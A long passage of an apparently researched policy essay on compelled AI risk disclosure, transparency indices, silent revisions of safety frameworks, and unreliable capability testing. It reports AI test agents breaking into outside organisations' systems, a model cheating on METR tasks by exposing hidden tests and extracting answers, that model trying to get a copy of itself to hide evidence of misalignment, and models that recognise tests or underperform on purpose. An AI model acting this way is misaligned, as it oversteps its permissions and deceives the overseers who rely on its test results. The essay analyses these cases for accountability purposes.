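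Scientific disagreement makes such an estimate even more vulnerable to legal challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as widely about AI catastrophes. Supporters of disclosure can answer that a cancer warning makes a company repeat the state's message, while a developer would publish its own figure. That difference is real, but it didn't save the law in *Sanchez*, under which companies also gave their own assessments.

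Requiring an estimate only from developers that already have one might not solve the problem either. In *X Corp.*, California stressed that companies had to report a position on hate speech only if their policies contained one. Judge Smith did not think this was decisive.

A law requiring developers to state calibrated uncertainty would be among the easiest to defend constitutionally if it asked how often the answers a model called "likely" were right, because that is a measurement. Requiring a company's own estimate of the risk of a catastrophe would be the hardest to defend. Requirements to disclose training data, capability limits and test results would be easier to defend than that, provided they ask for what the developer did and found.

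SB 53's summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments fall in between. Developers choose their own thresholds and wording, which helps the state defend the requirement, but the state defines the risk and developers have to say how they judged it. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a law requiring online businesses to report the risks their products posed to children, because the law made the businesses "opine on" harmful content. Before *Sanchez*, California could have answered that a pathogen, unlike a social media post, is not speech, so reporting on it doesn't require a company to judge what other people say. That answer is weaker now that the court has also objected to reports on climate risk.

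None of this changes a developer's moral obligations to the public or what it must report to regulators in Europe. SB 53's ban on false statements raises a separate question, because the ban doesn't require anyone to speak.

### Help to attackers

Disclosing how a safeguard fails can help people get around it. Suppose a developer's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests in 49 languages but only 80% in one. An attacker who picks a language at random gets through about 1.4% of the time. An attacker who learns from the system card which language is weak gets through 20% of the time, about 14 times as often.

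The usual reply comes from software security, where researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the maker first and publish the details only after it has had time to fix the flaw. The developer could repair the filter and then describe the weakness. It could also publish the average success rate immediately and name the language only to a regulator. SB 53 already allows for this by letting developers redact their documents to protect public safety.

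Developers can't always fix a model as reliably as a programmer can fix a line of code. If they train it to refuse one harmful request, it may still answer another version of it. A rule that allows publication after 90 days works badly if the weakness still exists by then. In such cases, opponents of compulsory disclosure are right that the details should stay private, possibly for years.

How much secrecy helps depends on how hard the weakness is to find. An attacker who sent 20 requests in each of the 50 languages would expect about four to succeed in the weak language and usually none in any one of the others. A program can send those 1,000 requests in an afternoon, although the developer might notice and close the account. Secrecy does little to stop a skilled attacker from finding such a weakness. It helps more when a weakness took experts weeks to find, as in METR's work on Anthropic's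 monitoring systems.

The security argument hardly applies to many of the facts that customers want. Learning that a model makes bookkeeping errors when records span several files does not make anyone more dangerous. The argument also gives companies that do not want to admit to a weak safeguard an excuse, because they can call the weakness sensitive.

### Why silence may be safer

Laws against false statements can also discourage true ones. Suppose a developer's chief scientist wants to publish her estimate that the company's model has a 15% chance of causing serious harm. Publishing it would give the Attorney General a statement to examine under SB 53, and an investigator could ask where the figure came from and demand the messages in which a colleague said 40%. The company risks a fine if a court finds the statement false or misleading and gains little if it is accurate, so its lawyer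 tells her not to publish.

SB 53's good-faith exemption should protect the scientist, but only after someone has challenged the statement, and the company may have to pay lawyers a great deal to show that the exemption applies. If there is a one in 100 chance of an investigation that would cost $3 million to answer, the expected cost of publishing is $30,000. That isn't enough to explain why a company large enough for SB 53 to fine would stay silent.

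A company would probably worry more about a headline such as "Scientist sees 15% chance of disaster" than about SB 53's ban on false statements, and the headline could scare off customers even without the law. In *X Corp.*, Judge Smith similarly recognised that social media companies would face a backlash however they dealt with controversial posts. SB 53 therefore adds only modestly to companies' existing reasons for silence. It probably also discourages reassurance more than it discourages warnings, since an Attorney General is more likely to sue over a claim of "no biological risk" than over an estimate that proved too pessimistic.

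Large developers have to summarise their assessments, so they can't stay completely silent. But a cautious lawyer will prefer a vague summary, because it gives an investigator much less to test than a number like "15%". The good-faith exemption doesn't correct this, because it reduces the risk of giving an honest number but leaves a vague summary as safe as before.

The greater danger is that staff stop being frank with each other. If safety researchers expect an investigator or an injured customer's lawyer to read their estimates, they may share those estimates only in conversation, or not at all. O'Neill made a similar point about people who know that everything they write will become public. The company would then have less information when deciding whether to release a model, and an auditor would have less to find. The exemption, however, gives companies a reason to keep records, because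 they need them to show that their statements were reasonable. Careful companies have less reason than careless ones to avoid keeping records, since the records would show whether a company listened to its safety team.

Legislators could reduce the problem by giving forecasts stronger legal protection. American securities law already protects many corporate forecasts if the company identifies them as forecasts and adds meaningful warnings. A similar rule for AI could protect any numerical estimate that a developer publishes with the method behind it and the range of opinion on its safety team. The developer would then face almost no legal risk for publishing an honest estimate of 15%.

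### A voluntary alternative

Opponents of compulsion can point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as an existing alternative. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

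A voluntary agreement like this avoids most of the objections to a legal duty. A company that freely agreed to speak can't complain that the state compelled it, and an auditor can examine secrets without publishing them. Staff need not fear a fine if an estimate turns out wrong. The signatories can also update their promises faster than a legislature can amend a statute. xAI's decision to sign the accord is consistent with its lawsuit against California, because the company objects to compulsion.

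The drawback of voluntary commitments is that a company can withdraw when keeping them becomes expensive, which is when the public most needs them. The terms reported so far also concern how companies control and check themselves, so a hospital choosing between two models would still depend on what each developer decided to publish.

The accord does not replace state law, but the federal government has been trying to limit state law in other ways. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones, including any that might compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration has to persuade judges or Congress. By May 2026 the Justice Department had joined a separate xAI lawsuit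 against Colorado's AI Act, according to the references in AI Law Wiki's *News May 07 2026* (2026).

Supporters of a single national rule argue that a developer sells the same model in every state and shouldn't have to write fifty different reports about it. The burden is smaller than that for now, because New York copied most of its requirements from California. But deadlines for reporting incidents already differ, Illinois has added audits, and more states may follow.

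Federal legislation wouldn't necessarily make disclosure voluntary. The FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory, and another bipartisan bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set rules for disclosing training data, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold. Both would compel disclosure, and a federal law has to satisfy the First Amendment just as a state law does.

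Either bill might be an improvement for someone who wants uniform rules, but someone who thinks candour should be voluntary would prefer Congress to block the state laws without replacing them. American developers would then owe the public only what they had promised, apart from general duties such as not deceiving their customers.

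## Whether developers report candidly without compulsion

A law requiring developers to tell the public what it needs to know adds little beyond paperwork if they already do so. Developers were publishing system cards and safety frameworks before any law required it, as California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53. Several groups of researchers have since measured how much these documents contain and how openly companies revise them. Most of the data come from before January 2026, when California's two disclosure laws began to apply, so they mainly show what companies did voluntarily.

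### A hundred pieces of information

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored major developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products build on. A company earns one point for each of the index's 100 indicators by making the information public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports the results of the third edition, which came out in December 2025. Exame was still reporting those results in October 2026, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

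In the third edition, 34 indicators cover what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and risks, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven filled in reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. The remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, were not scored. Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed on 89% of their 1,300 decisions. Companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

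| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall from 58 to 41 partly reflects changes to the indicators, so it doesn't show that companies became that much more secretive. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same indicators as the first edition, but in 2025 the researchers kept only nine unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and altered the other 36, often to make them stricter. A company could previously earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Scores had also risen in 2024 partly because the researchers began asking companies for reports, and the companies they had scored before responded by publishing new information on about 17 indicators each.

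There are stronger signs that disclosure has declined. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies its researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among the companies that stopped submitting reports. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six. The new indicators applied to all six companies, so the larger falls probably result from what those companies did.

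IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can publish almost everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM's model was small, and the company put its total cost at about $10 million. A developer that spends far more has more to lose if a rival copies its model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, public rankings will bring large developers up to average but no higher.

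### What companies leave out

The averages differ widely by topic:

| Topic | Average share of available points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| How people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power and environmental impact | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
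| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Protections for products built on the model | 75% |

Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the properties of their training data, and only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed. Wan and colleagues partly blame copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A company that lists the books it trained on may give their authors evidence for a lawsuit. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that developers may rationally break a disclosure law to avoid this risk, since the penalty under California's unfair competition law is at most $2,500 per violation. Companies that would break such a law are unlikely to disclose the same information voluntarily.

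Companies are more willing to publish facts that help them sell, such as a good coding score. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four published tests of its risks when they released it. Three reported how well their safeguards worked. Publishing a bad safety score may help an injured customer sue.

Even the capability results are hard to check. Only two companies released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests, and none reported how much the test questions overlapped with the training data.

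The index barely measures whether companies state calibrated uncertainty. None of its 100 indicators concerns the probability of a harm, so a company could score 100 without disclosing how likely it thinks a serious accident is.

The index also measures whether a company has published something, not whether it is true. Every indicator counts equally, so a company gains as much by reporting how much water it used in training as by reporting its tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer that put all its effort into safety testing could fairly object to this weighting. Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers behind the index, also co-wrote the California report that recommended more transparency. The researchers publish the evidence and reasoning for each score, so a sceptic can check whether their views affected the results.

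### Documents that are hard to find and compare

Public information can still be hard to find. For the six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues searched public sources themselves and had an AI agent search them too. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the researchers had found on an average of eight. If experts who spend weeks looking overlook this much, a hospital choosing between two models will overlook more.

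*AI Transparency Atlas* examines how inconsistently developers organise what they publish, using documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It found 947 different section names, with information about how to use a model spread across 97 of them. More than nine in ten of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, but only about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often briefly. Most of the developers on Hugging Face are much smaller than OpenAI, so these cards are better evidence about the wider industry than about frontier developers.

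The same researchers also had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 AI models. For each item, the graders voted on whether the documents covered it in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out. Items on safety carried the most weight. Documentation of tests for deceptive behaviour scored worst, losing 148 of the 200 points available across the 50 models.

xAI scored about 80% in this exercise, but only 14 out of 100 in Stanford's index. Part of the gap comes from what the researchers chose to reward. Stanford gives 34 points for information about data, computing power and other inputs, of which xAI earned at most three. The Atlas gives 45% of the marks for safety tests and severe risks, and 15% for data. Someone who cares about copyright and someone who cares about misuse could therefore look at the same company and disagree about whether it is open. The Atlas's grades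 also deserve less trust, because language models assigned them for less than six cents per model.

Legal duties don't automatically improve model cards. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined 1,394 Hugging Face model cards that mentioned the AI Act, about a month after some of the act's transparency obligations began to apply. Of these, 1,128 mentioned it mainly in short statements about compliance or responsibility, which typically identified who was responsible for complying without explaining how they had complied. The study covered only cards in English and may have missed developers that complied without naming the act.

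### Promises with room to spare

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks in a study published in December 2025 and found that most of them promised little that anyone could hold the company to. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on each of the 65 criteria would have scored 54%, so companies could do much better using practices that already exist.

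The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and combining the best practices would have earned 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most also scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks.

The criterion most relevant to calibrated uncertainty is whether a company says how much risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state both the probability and the severity, and every company scored below 25%. Without compulsion, developers have not put numbers on the risks they are willing to take, and their frameworks tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

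Many companies also wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". A company can't break a promise like that, but the wording isn't necessarily dishonest, since a company that hadn't decided when it would pause would have to use the same words. These scores are better evidence that companies have promised little than that they are hiding something.

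The benchmark is also demanding. It comes from an earlier proposal by a group that included Siméon Campos, one of Stelling's co-authors, and draws on industries with decades of practice, such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They assessed only what companies had written down, so a company would have lost marks for leaving good auditors out of its framework, but not for ignoring the framework in practice.

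### Changes that readers can't see

A company can also weaken a promise without telling anyone. To measure how often this happens, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each had published to explain its revisions (*Silent Revision*, 2026). Seven developers had revised their frameworks at least once. Zhu recorded what happened to each of 710 commitments across twelve revisions.

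A change counted as material if the company was now bound differently, for example because "will" had become "may" or the rule covered fewer models. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn of the change. Suppose a company revises four commitments:

| Old version | New version | Company's explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| We will test every new model | We will test every major new model | Nothing | Silent |
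| We will give outside testers access | We may give outside testers access | "We have updated our approach to outside testing" | Partly announced |
| We will publish results within 90 days | We will publish results within 30 days | "We will publish results sooner" | Announced |
| We will hire a security auditor every year | No such commitment | Nothing | Silent |

Under the lenient standard, only the two changes the company never mentioned count as silent, so the rate is 50%. The rate rises to 75% under the strict standard, which includes the partly announced change because a reader would not learn that outside testing had become optional. Three of the four changes weaken or remove a commitment.

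Eight of the twelve revisions came with some explanation. These eight contained 392 material changes, and the explanations left out 64% of them by the strict standard and 30% by the lenient one. By the strict standard, the share left out ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 to 86% for Microsoft's revision. xAI made the other four revisions, and Zhu found no explanation for any of them. xAI's latest appeared in June 2026, when SB 53 already required large developers to publish a justification for a material change.

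Some of the silent or partly announced changes were important:

- Anthropic had committed to pausing if its ability to build models outran its safety procedures. In the next version it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk".
- OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. In the new version only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remained, and none of the twelve items in its change log mentioned this.
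- Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the pace of AI development as an example of a dangerous acceleration. It removed the figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

DeepMind's change matters particularly because it makes the wording less precise. An outsider could have argued about whether progress had doubled, but would find it much harder to show that progress has accelerated "substantially".

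Companies can announce bad news plainly when they choose to. Meta stated in its change log that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

A long explanation did not guarantee full disclosure. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy but left 58 of 86 material changes undisclosed by the strict standard. Comparing the texts directly works better. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of five other revisions, and in the one Zhu traced in full, the mark-up showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries clearly identified only three.

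#### Weaker promises

Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to about 48% of all changes. Adding a promise to hold an annual meeting doesn't make up for dropping a promise to pause training, but readers who see only the 75% may think the frameworks shrank, when several grew. Weakening a commitment can also be a sensible correction, for instance if it required a test that turned out to be useless.

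Companies were about as likely to mention a weakened commitment as a strengthened one, but they were vaguer about the weakened ones. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent, compared with 33% and 30% on the lenient standard. The difference was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, which would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Zhu doesn't claim that companies meant to mislead. The people who write a change log may be keener to describe what they have just built.

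#### How far to trust the figures

Zhu, who had a hypothesis about the result, wrote the rules for classifying changes and settled the disputed cases. No other person classified the changes independently. Claude models did the first round of classification and all the later checks, which is awkward because their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study.

Two Claude models that had not taken part in the first round almost always agreed with Zhu's final decisions on whether a change was material, and nearly as often on its direction. They agreed much less on whether the company had announced it, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is below the 0.667 that the scale's inventor requires for even tentative conclusions. A review lowered the lenient rate from 53% in an earlier round of classification to 30%, but lowered the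 strict rate only from 67% to 64%, so the 64% is much more reliable than the 30%.

The rates also depend on what counts as one commitment. If a company makes three safety tests optional and writes only "we have updated our testing requirements", that could be one partly announced change or three. When Zhu counted changed sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The headline figures also exclude the five revisions for which Anthropic published a mark-up, so they make the company look less open than its full record does.

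Unlike most of the other measurements, Zhu's also covers the period after SB 53 took effect. The strict rate was 60% for three revisions before that date and 67% for five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse, but they give no sign that it made companies more open about what they had changed.

### Accidents in 2026

How soon a company admits to an accident tests its candour more directly than what it puts in a planned publication. The reporting rules in California and Europe mainly cover what companies tell officials, so companies have had a good deal of choice about when to tell the public.

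Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which made the attack public on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. The Guardian reported OpenAI's admission on July 22. On August 26, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack, and METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

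OpenAI took only two days to go from discovery to admission, and it did far more than issue a press release by letting outsiders investigate and publish. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators might eventually have traced it to OpenAI, so the case shows only how the company behaved when secrecy was unlikely to last.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest test was in April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic volunteered this account, though how promptly it did so depends on when it discovered the breaches. The disclosure also came about a week after OpenAI's admission. By then, journalists had begun asking about such incidents, and keeping quiet may have looked riskier.

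Other disclosures came late. OpenAI was slow to notify Australia about an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and Google confirmed an incident only after a press report.

Even when nobody is hurt, a delay in reporting can keep other developers who run similar tests from learning from the mistake in time. If the industry had known about the April breaches by May, OpenAI might have secured its own tests before July.

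These cases can't show what share of accidents companies disclose. If companies had ten accidents and reported six within a week, the public would see six prompt reports and know nothing of the other four. To measure candour, someone would need access to the companies' internal records.

### What voluntary practice has achieved

Opponents of compulsion can fairly reply that companies volunteered nearly everything the researchers measured. Some companies still do more than the law requires. Anthropic, for example, often publishes a marked-up copy of its revised framework, though neither California nor the European Union requires it.

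Public pressure can also lead companies to disclose more without a law. An earlier study cited by Wan and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. When the index included this topic in 2025, eight of its 13 companies disclosed their security measures, some for the first time.

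But this kind of pressure depends on companies choosing to respond, and fewer did in 2025 than in 2024. Even the more open companies disclose selectively. Anthropic did not publish a mark-up of its largest revision, which Zhu found was the one that loosened its promises to act alone. It also withdrew three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so readers can't check the company's account of what it changed. The largest developers have voluntarily disclosed very little about their training data or the probability of serious harm.

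A legal minimum can also lead companies to lower the standards they had set for themselves. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying the change was "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a review once a year.

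## Whether the limits of a model can be measured and reported

A developer can report its model's limits honestly and still be wrong. Suppose a model fails every task in a hacking test and its developer reports that it can't hack. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have failed because the testers set it up badly, the tasks were faulty, or it recognised the test and held back. A duty to report limits is useful only to the extent that developers can tell these explanations apart.

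### One model, two scores

A model needs software, called a harness, to take a test. The harness shows the model each task, carries out the model's actions and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see. The harness can affect the score more than the model does.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, and the 62.7% run about $26,000. With its reasoning effort set to "none",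 Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best result with the Standard harness.

OpenAI had run into the same problem two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on the games. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh every time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material, without changing the model, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

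The low score was embarrassing, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to investigate. But a low score on a test of biological weapons skills helps a developer release its model, so weak elicitation is likely to go uncorrected longest in the tests that matter most for safety.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter harness to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Someone judging how dangerous a model is should use the higher score, because an attacker can choose the better software, but a customer needs a score from the settings they will use.

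Scores from different harnesses can't be meaningfully compared. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness and Astra had not. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

The human comparison also depends on what is counted. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, but the score also measures how few moves a player needs, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Sol's 38.3% looks much weaker against a human baseline of 100% than against that estimate.

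### Broken tasks

Benchmarks themselves can be faulty. In SWE-bench Pro, a model must complete tasks taken from the history of real software projects by writing code that passes hidden tests. OpenAI recommended it as a replacement for an older, unreliable benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), but withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

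An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the whole set. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the whole set. Neither review included a close look at the tasks the filter had passed, so the true number may be higher.

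Some of the faults lower scores and others raise them. Some hidden tests are so strict that a working function fails if its name differs from the one the test requires. Other tests check so little of the requested feature that half-finished code passes. The remaining faults are in the instructions, which may leave out a requirement or point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

In eight months the best models went from passing 23.3% of the public tasks to passing 80.3%. A model at 80.3% passes 587 tasks, but OpenAI's two counts found only 482 and 531 sound tasks in the public set. Even a model that solved every sound task must therefore have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have passed them fairly, either by guessing what an overly strict test required or because the test was too lax. Some models also copied the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI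 coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding solutions taken from the projects' own records.

Passing or failing such a test is therefore weak evidence of what a model can or cannot do. This matters beyond leaderboards because OpenAI says it draws on such measurements when making decisions about deployment and safety.

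### How to count a cheat

When a model cheats on a test, testers have to decide how to interpret its success. METR (2026) had this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model completes tasks of that length with a 50% success rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

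METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored it:

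| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because METR had no data on several of the longest tasks after it excluded the cheating.

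The usual rule, which counts a cheat as a failure, makes sense if the question is whether the model will do a job as instructed. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model clever enough to steal the answer might also have been able to work it out. Counting cheats as successes probably overstates it, because most real jobs have no answer file to steal. METR called none of the figures robust, and instead used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

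METR could give a single range of 75 to 350 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If a developer had published only "11.3 hours" for Sol, readers would have assumed that this figure was about as reliable as the earlier one.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 10% of real jobs, but detects nine out of ten tests and always follows its instructions in those. Testers will see it exceed its instructions in only 1% of runs. Running the test 10,000 times would give them a precise estimate of 1%, which is still wrong by a factor of ten. A model could also deliberately fail a test of dangerous skills, and its developer would then report a limit that doesn't exist.

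METR observed that Sol had "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

METR nevertheless found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, which suggests the company would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

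A bad result counts against the model and a good one arouses suspicion, so developers seem to lose either way unless testers look at evidence other than the model's behaviour in the test. They can read the model's raw reasoning, and METR had access to Sol's. They can also check whether the developer has trained the model on that reasoning in ways that would teach it to hide its intentions, and compare how the model behaves in tests with how it behaves in ordinary work inside the company. METR points out that this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which conventional pre-release testing doesn't provide.

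### How much chance can explain

Even a sound test with an honest model gives a slightly different result each time. If a model solves 70 of 100 tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind may be somewhat higher or lower. The usual margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For a model that solves 70 of 100 tasks, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about nine points, so the 95% interval runs from 61% to 79%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. If last year's model scored 66% on a similar test of 100 tasks, the four-point improvement could easily be luck.

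The standard margin-of-error formula is unreliable when a model never fails during testing, because it gives a margin of zero. Testers can instead calculate the highest true failure rate at which a perfect record would still be plausible. If a model fails in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 runs without a failure still allow a true failure rate of about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

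| Independent runs | 95% interval if the model succeeds in 70% | Highest plausible failure rate if it never fails |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54% to 86% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 61% to 79% | 3% |
| 300 | 65% to 75% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 69.5% to 70.5% | 0.01% |

A service that handles a million requests a day with a 1% failure rate would fail 10,000 times a day. A developer that wants to claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 test runs without a failure, which is affordable for a short question but very expensive for a task that takes a model eight hours.

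The runs also have to be independent. If a developer runs 30 tasks ten times each and the model always does the same thing on the same task, the 300 runs provide only 30 independent results. The highest plausible failure rate on new tasks is then 9.5%, not 1%.

These calculations don't account for a bad test harness, broken tasks or a model that detects it is being tested. METR's interval for its usual scoring rule is 5 to 40 hours, and both of its other estimates fall outside that range. A developer that reports an interval without disclosing the choices behind it may therefore make readers too confident in the result.

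### A null result in biology

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work shows how hard it is to report that a test found nothing. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests.

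The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. The group with AI was therefore 0.79 times as likely to succeed (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The wide interval matters more than the 0.79. About 6.6% of people without AI succeeded, so the result is compatible with AI cutting that rate to under 2% or raising it to about 17%. A company that reported "AI gives novices no help in making viruses" would be claiming far more than the trial found. Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, which is also rather strong when the data are compatible with more than a doubling. In their discussion, they say more carefully that the low number of successes limits what can be concluded from the result.

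The researchers planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were much lower, and at those rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results in the trial point towards a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference met that standard. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they designed afterwards and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

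With so many figures available, a company could choose one that suits it. Registration in advance limits this because readers can see which result was supposed to count. A fair summary might read: "We found no significant difference in completion, but too few people finished for us to rule out a large effect. On single tasks, AI probably helped somewhat. We tested mid-2025 models, and participants had four hours of training on them."

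The last sentence is needed because the trial doesn't describe the worst case. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model, and more skilled users might have got more help from it. The models were also a year old by the summer of 2026. But the participants had a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

The trial also shows that tests can overstate the danger a model poses. Answering questions about cell culture correctly is different from teaching a beginner to keep cells alive. The models had done very well on written biology tests, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

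### What an honest report contains

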